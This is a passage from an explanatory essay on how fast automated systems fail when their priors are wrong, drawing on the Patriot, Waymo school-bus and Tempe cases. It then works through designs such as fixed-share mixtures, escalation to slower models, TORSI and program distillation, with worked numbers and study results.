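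With a base rate like that, even a rare error matters. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is only about one in 20,000, but of the nine missiles and two aircraft, nearly one target in five was friendly. The missing reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Take 4,000 to 1 as rough prior odds that an approaching object is friendly, and suppose that one friendly aircraft in ten fails to answer. Silence then makes a missile at most ten times as likely as before, which still leaves odds of 400 to 1 that the object is friendly. To bring the odds to even, the flight path would have to be 400 times as common among missiles as among friendly aircraft, and an ordinary descent is unlikely to be such strong evidence. (A crew that might be the target can reasonably fire at less than even odds, but not at any odds.)

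The board recommended repairing the identification system, which had performed badly in exercises before the war. It also recommended sharing more information between air defence units and giving operators more control over the battery's main actions. The British inquiry led to a check of every aircraft's transponder after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

### Waymo cars and school buses, 2025 and 2026

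In autumn 2025, Waymo driverless taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses, then drove past while the buses' red lights were still flashing. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the problem to a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The rule had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, the software sometimes inferred that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way. It gave priority to moving even though the flashing lights should have outweighed that guess.

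The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and by 17 November the company had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The violations continued. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Stopping had given the car time to check, but the answer it received was wrong.

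By November 2026, NHTSA was examining whether the update had fixed the defect. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency opened a query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA also has to establish what caused the later incidents, and there may be more than one cause.

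### Four mechanisms

These failures involve four mechanisms, and extra time helps with some of them much more than others:

| Mechanism | Clearest example | Would a few more seconds have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| A possibility missing from the prior | Tempe: a person crossing away from a crosswalk | Probably not, because the software kept choosing between the same wrong explanations |
| Evidence discarded | Tempe: the pedestrian's earlier positions | Only if the software had kept them |
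| A changed base rate | Patriot: settings for heavy missile attack in a sky full of friendly aircraft | Probably, in the Tornado case |
| A fast response to a wrong classification | San Francisco: pulling over after a supposed side collision | Probably, if remote staff had used them to stop the car from moving |

Most of the cases involve more than one mechanism. The Tempe car failed to consider a possibility and also discarded evidence, and either failure might have been harmless without the other. A tracker that kept the pedestrian's earlier positions could have predicted the crossing from her movement alone. The Patriot crew also responded fast to a wrong classification. The first school bus violations fit the last row too, because the car wrongly classified itself as an obstruction, although it had enough time.

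Only the Patriot crew and, in its last seconds, the Tempe car were under real time pressure when they made their harmful decisions. The Cruise taxi had stopped, and the Waymo cars had stopped or slowed for the bus. Their software responded as if moving were urgent, when staying still was possible and safer. Acting quickly gained nothing, so time pressure can't excuse those decisions.

A system can also detect a hazard correctly and still respond too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane on a high-speed road. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. According to a separate NHTSA notice, Waymo also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones and continue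 at speed. These temporary measures keep the cars out of places where their fast response is wrong, without changing the response itself.

### ACAS X, a fast system built around uncertainty

ACAS X is an aircraft collision avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. When another aircraft comes too close, it has only seconds to advise pilots to climb or descend. Its predecessor, TCAS, relies on rules that experts wrote by hand. For ACAS X, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had a computer work out the best advice in advance for a very large number of possible situations and store the results in a table.

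The calculation works backwards from the moment when the two aircraft are closest. In a toy version, two aircraft are at the same height. At each step, their difference in height has a one in four chance of shifting up one level and the same chance of shifting down one level. Otherwise it stays the same. Advice to climb or descend moves one aircraft by a further level and has a penalty of 1 point. Being at the same height at the end has a penalty of 100.

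With one step left, waiting leaves the aircraft level half the time, an expected penalty of 50. A climb leaves them level only a quarter of the time, so its expected penalty is 25 plus 1. With two steps left, waiting leads half the time to the position just calculated, worth 26 points, and half the time to a gap of one level, which another point's worth of advice makes safe. The average is 13.5. Continuing in this way gives:

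| Steps left | Expected penalty for waiting | Expected penalty for advising a climb |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 50 | 26 |

With four steps left, the system should wait, because the aircraft may well drift apart and there is still time to act later. With three or fewer left, it should advise a climb. A computer calculates in advance how much evidence to wait for, so the system on board only has to look up the answer.

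The real table takes account of the difference in height between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they pass and any advice already given. About once a second, the system uses its sensors to estimate how probable each of several possible situations is. It weights the stored penalties by these probabilities and gives the advice with the lowest average penalty. If the other aircraft does something unexpected, the next lookup can reverse the advice.

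ACAS X acts quickly on prior assumptions but still responds to evidence. Uber's software in Tempe assigned each object one type and one predicted path at a time, while ACAS X averages over possibilities. To limit false alarms, Uber used a fixed delay, however strong the evidence was. ACAS X instead assigns a penalty to each needless alert, so it can alert immediately when a collision is likely enough to outweigh that penalty.

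In its developers' simulations, ACAS X lowered the risk of collision while giving fewer alerts than TCAS. But the table can give bad advice if the model used to compute it is wrong, for example about how aircraft move or how quickly pilots respond. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used theorem-proving software to check an early version and found situations in which its advice conflicted with their conditions for safety. The designers also had an easier problem than designers of driverless cars, because there is no equivalent in the air of a person pushing a bicycle, few aircraft are close together at once, and aircraft usually report their height by radio.

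### Why accident reports can't show how often fast assumptions helped

When a fast assumption prevents an accident, there is usually nothing to investigate. A collection of accident reports would therefore contain failures of fast assumptions even if those assumptions saved many more lives than they took.

Uber's one-second delay may have prevented more crashes than it made worse, but only those it made worse would appear in a report as its effect. Suppose it prevented 1,000 needless emergency stops for each real emergency it made worse, and one needless stop in 200 would have led to a rear-end crash. The delay would then have prevented five crashes for each one it made worse. The true numbers are unknown. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test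 car. Needless braking can cause such crashes, but so can an inattentive driver behind a car that brakes normally. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

Accident reports also don't show how much a warning sign should count. That depends on how much more common the sign is before accidents than at other times, and the reports cover only the accidents. Koopman argues that a pedestrian stopping in the next lane, with traffic approaching, should have alerted the Cruise taxi to danger. That may be right, but how strongly the taxi should have reacted depends on how often people stop there and no collision follows. If that happens thousands of times for each collision, a car that brakes hard every time may cause more injuries than it prevents. A milder response, such as easing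 off the accelerator, would need much less evidence to justify.

The Defense Science Board's review is more informative in this respect, because it covers the Patriot's successes as well as its failures. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But even this record doesn't show how much the speed helped, since a slower procedure with more human checks might have stopped all nine too.

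It is also hard to compare a machine with people using only reports about the machine. In the Austin incident, six vehicles passed the stopped school bus, and only one was the Waymo car. The others don't excuse it, but they show why we can't tell from a list of Waymo's violations whether its cars are better or worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. We would need to know how often each group fails to stop when it meets a stopped bus.

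Simulations such as Uber's and Volvo's come closer to a fair test because they run a different system through the same event. But both companies chose a fatal crash, where almost any system that braked earlier would look better. To measure the delay's benefit, Uber would also have had to replay its uneventful trips, including the roughly 50,000 earlier runs of the same route, and count the needless stops a car without the delay would have made.

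## How can a system be fast without being dogmatic?

A fast system can fail because its prior leaves out a possibility or is too strong, because a base rate has changed, or because the system has too little time to use the evidence. Some designs keep the prior open to correction, while others do the slow thinking when delay does little harm.

### Reserve a little probability for an alternative

The cheapest safeguard is to keep a small share of probability on a broad alternative. Suppose the warehouse robot's fast prior, F, gives each aisle a 1% chance of being blocked, and the alternative, A, gives each aisle a 50% chance. The robot puts 99% of its probability on F and 1% on A. The mixture M then gives any sequence of aisles x the probability

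M(x) = 0.99 × F(x) + 0.01 × A(x).

Neither term can be negative, so M(x) is at least 0.99 × F(x) and at least 0.01 × A(x). Now measure loss as for Solomonoff's prior, but with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits) instead of the bit. Since −ln 0.99 is 0.01 and −ln 0.01 is 4.6,

loss of M ≤ loss of F + 0.01, and loss of M ≤ loss of A + 4.6.

These limits apply to the total loss, however long the sequence. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) derives the same result for any number of predictors and any data. The mixture's loss exceeds the best predictor's by at most −ln of that predictor's starting weight.

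The reserve protects against large losses and adds little loss when F is right. If half the aisles are blocked, F alone loses about 1.6 nats more per aisle than A, or 1,600 nats over 1,000 aisles. The mixture loses at most 4.6 nats more than A in total. Raising the reserve to 10% would lower that limit to 2.3 nats but increase the mixture's extra loss when F is right to 0.1 nats.

The robot also corrects itself quickly. A blocked aisle is 50 times as likely under A as under F, so two blocked aisles in a row raise the odds on A from 1:99 to about 25:1. But the reserve barely changes the prediction for the first aisle, where M gives a 1.5% chance of a blockage instead of 1%. It also doesn't help an agent whose own actions keep it from seeing the evidence, such as the trapped version of AIXI, which had a 9% reserve and never used it.

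The alternative has to be broad enough to cover what the fast prior leaves out. For Uber's car in Tempe, a suitable alternative might have been that the object, whatever it was, would keep moving as it had been.

The bound leaves out the computation needed to run the alternative. If F takes 10 milliseconds and A takes two seconds, the exact mixture takes at least two seconds. Often the robot doesn't need the exact mixture. A's answer must lie between 0 and 1, so when F gives a 1% chance of a blockage, the mixture must lie between 0.99% and 1.99%. If the robot stops only for a 5% risk, A's answer can't change what the robot does at this corner, and the robot can run A afterwards, when it has time to update the weights. If the robot should stop for a 1.5% risk, it has to wait for A or stop to be safe.

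### Fixed share, for a world that changes

An ordinary mixture can become dogmatic after one of its hypotheses has been right for a long time. Suppose F is right for 1,000 aisles, ten of them blocked. The odds against A are then about 10^279 to 1. If an operator moves the robot to a warehouse where half the aisles are blocked, the robot must observe about 400 more aisles before A returns to even odds.

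Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed a remedy called fixed share. After each aisle, the robot does the following:

1. Multiply each predictor's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
2. Take a fixed fraction α of every weight and put it in a common pool.
3. Divide the pool equally among the predictors.

With two predictors and α at 1%, no weight can fall below 0.5%. While F is right, A's weight usually stays near 1%, so two blocked aisles in a row raise it to about 96%, even if F has been right for years. This minimum weight also causes some needless caution. A single blocked aisle raises the predicted risk at the next corner to 18%, and a robot that stops for a 5% risk would stop at the next three corners.

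The guarantee compares the robot with a rival that knows in advance when each change will come and which predictor to use. For k predictors, t rounds and m stretches between changes,

extra loss ≤ m × ln k + (t − 1) × (−s × ln α − (1 − s) × ln(1 − α)),

where s is the actual frequency of changes, (m − 1)/(t − 1). With ten changes over 1,001 aisles and α at 1%, the limit is 64 nats. The robot would lose about as much by using F for 40 aisles in the wrong warehouse.

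Someone has to choose α beforehand. With only one change in those 1,001 aisles, the limit is 16 nats when α is 1% and 9 nats when it is 0.1%. Koolen and de Rooij point out that the penalty for a bad choice grows in proportion to time, and they describe methods that learn the rate or lower it gradually. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* gives a method whose extra loss is only that of estimating a coin's bias, but its memory use grows with the number of rounds.

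Fixed share itself needs only one weight per predictor and a small, constant amount of work on each. The predictors still have to run, and the robot has to find out whether each aisle was blocked.

### Escalation to a slower model

With escalation, a fast model answers when its confidence is high and passes the other cases to a slower model. Let p be the fast model's chance of being right on a case and s the slow model's chance. The slow model takes d seconds, and a mistake is as harmful as a delay of h seconds. Answering at once has an expected loss of (1 − p) × h, and passing the case on has one of d + (1 − s) × h. The fast model should therefore pass the case on if

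p < s − d/h.

Suppose 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard. The fast model takes 0.3 seconds and is right on 97% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. The slow model takes three seconds and is right on 98% of the easy cases and 85% of the hard ones. If a mistake is as bad as a 50-second delay, the fast model should answer by itself only when its accuracy is above 92% on easy cases or 79% on hard ones. It should therefore answer the easy cases and pass the hard ones to the slow model.

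| Method | Average wait | Mistakes | Total loss in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 0.3 s | 10.4% | 5.5 |
| Slow model alone | 3.0 s | 4.6% | 5.3 |
| Escalation, accurate confidence | 0.9 s | 5.4% | 3.6 |
| Escalation, fast model always 97% sure | 0.3 s | 10.4% | 5.5 |

In the last row, the fast model is as accurate as before but reports 97% confidence on the hard cases too, so it passes no cases to the slow model. The operator expects mistakes in 3% of cases and gets more than three times as many.

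In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) found both outcomes in real models. The models judged whether students had shown that they understood a mathematical idea, in 2,100 cases that human experts had also judged. Each small model stated its confidence, and Burleigh simulated passing the less confident answers to a larger model from the same company. The agreement scores are corrected for chance, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement with the experts.

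| Models | Small alone | Large alone | With escalation | Passed on | Slowest 5%, small alone | Slowest 5%, with escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.802 | 7% | over 2.9 s | over 8.2 s |
| GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 | 0.677 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 47% | over 1.2 s | over 10.5 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Pro | 0.740 | 0.810 | 0.783 | 13% | over 2.1 s | over 14.4 s |

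The Claude pair came close to the large model's agreement at 76% lower cost and 61% lower median latency. Haiku gave a random right answer higher confidence than a random wrong one 86% of the time. Gemini Flash-Lite did so only 68% of the time, and it gave just three different confidence values, all near certainty. No confidence threshold could bring the Gemini pair level with the large model. GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident, so it passed nearly half the cases to the large model.

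Escalation also makes hard cases slower to answer, because they go through both models in turn. That may be acceptable for marking, but a robot with a five-second deadline needs a safe action to take when the answer doesn't arrive in time.

In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), right and wrong answers had the same near-zero uncertainty in the models' word probabilities, so no threshold could separate them. When a model's confidence carries some information, correcting it before deciding whether to escalate can help. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that this correction, called calibration, consistently improved escalation from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one.

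A threshold that works in testing can also fail when conditions change. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) used a small image classifier that passed an image to a larger model when its confidence was below 70%. On clean images in ten categories, the two models together were right 92% of the time, close to the large model's 94% alone. Under noise, the large model stayed much more accurate than the small one, but the small model kept many images it should have passed on. Better escalation could have recovered about 19 percentage points of accuracy.

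Gradual damage was harder to notice. As images worsened over 30 frames, the share of images escalated fell from 51% to between 34% and 39%, and accuracy fell to between 80% and 85%. Yet the answers changed less from frame to frame, so an operator who watched only for erratic behaviour would have thought the system was improving. With 100 categories and severe noise, both models were right less than 10% of the time, so escalation could not help.

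A designer can guard against false confidence by also sending a random 2% of the confident answers for checking. In the example above, this would add 0.06 seconds to the average wait. If people then worked out the right answers, 200 checks would find about 21 mistakes instead of the expected six.

### Slow learning between fast decisions

Escalation still requires slow thinking during the task. Pan and colleagues avoid this with a method called TORSI, short for Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement. The fast model Jev plays alone on the live clock, and the slower GPT-6.1-sol acts as its teacher between games:

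1. Jev plays ten practice tasks in each type of game, and the system records its failures.
2. The teacher goes back to saved moments in those games, with the clock paused or slowed, and tries other actions.
3. The teacher drafts short instructions, and Jev tries them at its normal speed.
4. The new instructions replace the old ones only if they raise Jev's average score on ten separate validation tasks.

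One lesson for Mario was to release the jump button before starting another jump. One for Snake was to keep an escape route instead of chasing food into a dead end.

After two rounds, Jev's average score on tasks it had not practised rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. This closed most of the gap to its original paused score of 28.3. The whole process cost $24.39 in model fees, and Jev needed no help from the teacher while playing.

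Trying out the corrections mattered more than thinking about the failures. Instructions based only on recordings left the score at 13.08 after one round. Practice by the teacher alone gave 14.14, practice by Jev alone gave 13.07, and both together gave 19.35. The researchers didn't equalise the amount of practice, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because a recording shows the result of the action Jev took, not of the actions it could have taken. The teacher has time for experiments that an agent in a hurry would have to skip.

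The validation step also proved useful. It rejected the second round of instructions for Mario and Temple, which would have lowered test scores in both games, and accepted the second round for the other four, where test scores rose. But the validation scores predicted test scores poorly. With the first-round instructions, Jev averaged 47 on Temple's validation tasks and 25 on its test tasks.

The same instructions roughly doubled the average score of another fast model, StartLux 4B, from 12.22 to 25.05. A larger version improved on average but got worse at Tetris and Temple. These transfers were all within the same six games. The method also needs an environment it can reset, which might be possible in a warehouse simulator but not in a real collision.

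### Turning a model's ability into a program

A designer can go further and remove the model from the fast decision. In program distillation, a language model writes an ordinary computer program for a task, tests it, and keeps revising it. Only the finished program runs when a decision is needed. *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026) tested this on 27 simulated control tasks, including Pong, balancing a pole and making jointed figures walk.

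Their scores run from 0 to 1, and the simple starting programs averaged 0.204. With the standard procedure, Claude Opus 5 wrote the best programs, which averaged 0.728. PPO, a standard method that trains a neural network by trial and error, reached 0.656, but it had only one training run per task, so the programs' lead over it could change with more training. Two decision models similar to Jev scored 0.239 and 0.192, but they had no training on the individual tasks.

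Claude's programs took 23 hours to build, compared with about five for PPO. They completed all the tests in 96 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the better of the two decision models took about 74 hours on a graphics card. The simulators wait for each action, so the scores measure the quality of the decisions and not any further benefit from speed. More building time helped a little. With another model, GLM-5.3, running the process five times and keeping the best program for each task raised the average score from 0.718 to 0.746, but took about 400 hours instead of 38.

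The first successful revision accounted for 69% of the total gain on average, and changes to a program's structure usually brought larger gains than changes to its numbers. So the teacher seems to help mainly by finding a better approach, which a fast system would have little time to do for itself.

A person can read the finished program and look for missing cases, which is much harder with a neural network. But the program's rules stay fixed after deployment, so if the designer writes a base rate into the code as a constant, experience won't change it. The designer can instead have the program keep a running count or a fixed-share mixture, since either takes very little computation.

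### Act first and reflect while acting

An agent can also think while it acts. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues) tests this in simulated fires, floods and storms, where an agent has to rescue objects before they are damaged. The disaster continues while the agent thinks. A quick controller starts an action at once, and a language model in the background checks whether that action still makes sense. If it doesn't, the model substitutes another.

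The second version of the agent also stores an ordered list of objects to rescue. It replaces the list only when a staleness score passes a threshold. The score adds up the time since the plan was made, how far the agent has moved, changes in the objects (with valuable ones counting more) and changes in the hazard. The agent can calculate the score without calling the language model, so it spends time on a new plan only when the old one is likely to be out of date.

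| Agent | Wait before acting | Actions per attempt | Share of value saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.00 s | 26 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5, thinking before each action | 4.00 s | 9 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5, thinking before each action | 2.54 s | 11 | 0.25 |
| Simple rule with reflection | 0.00 s | 27 | 0.37 |
| Stored plan | 0.40 s | 20 | 0.40 |
| Stored plan with reflection | 0.38 s | 25 | 0.44 |

Reflection nearly doubled the value saved by the simple rule, but raised the value saved by the stored plan by only 0.04. Part of the new agents' advantage over the ordinary language models came from training. They used a version of GPT-3.5 trained on 1,000 expert examples, and that training alone raised GPT-3.5 from 0.25 to 0.35. The waiting times leave out the background computation, which a robot with one small processor would have to make time for.

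This design works well when the agent can undo its first action. Walking toward the wrong object wastes a few seconds. After the Cruise taxi's collision, a correction would have come too late, and the right reflex was to stay still.

### Which design for which problem

| Design | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small share on an alternative | A missing possibility, if the alternative covers it; a prior that is too strong | Running the alternative | Proof, for predictions only |
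| Fixed share | A changed base rate; a prior that has grown too strong | Running every predictor; some false alarms | Proof, for predictions only |
| Escalation | Too little time to think about every case | Long waits on hard cases | Tests on marking and images; fails when confidence is uninformative |
| TORSI | Too little time; missing possibilities that show up in practice | Model fees and an environment that can be reset | Six games, two rounds |
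| Program distillation | Too little time | Many hours of building | 27 simulated tasks, none on a live clock |
| Reflex, then reflection | Too little time; a plan that has gone out of date | Background computation | One simulated rescue setting |

The designs that save the most time do the least to keep a system open to evidence. Once TORSI's instructions or a distilled program are in use, they act as a fast prior like any other, and any errors in them remain until somebody starts another round of learning. Fixed share could show when another round is needed. If the robot's program runs alongside a broad alternative and the alternative's weight stays high for a day, the operator has a reason to slow the robot down and send its recent failures back to the teacher. The tests above cover these parts separately, so it is unclear how well they would work together.
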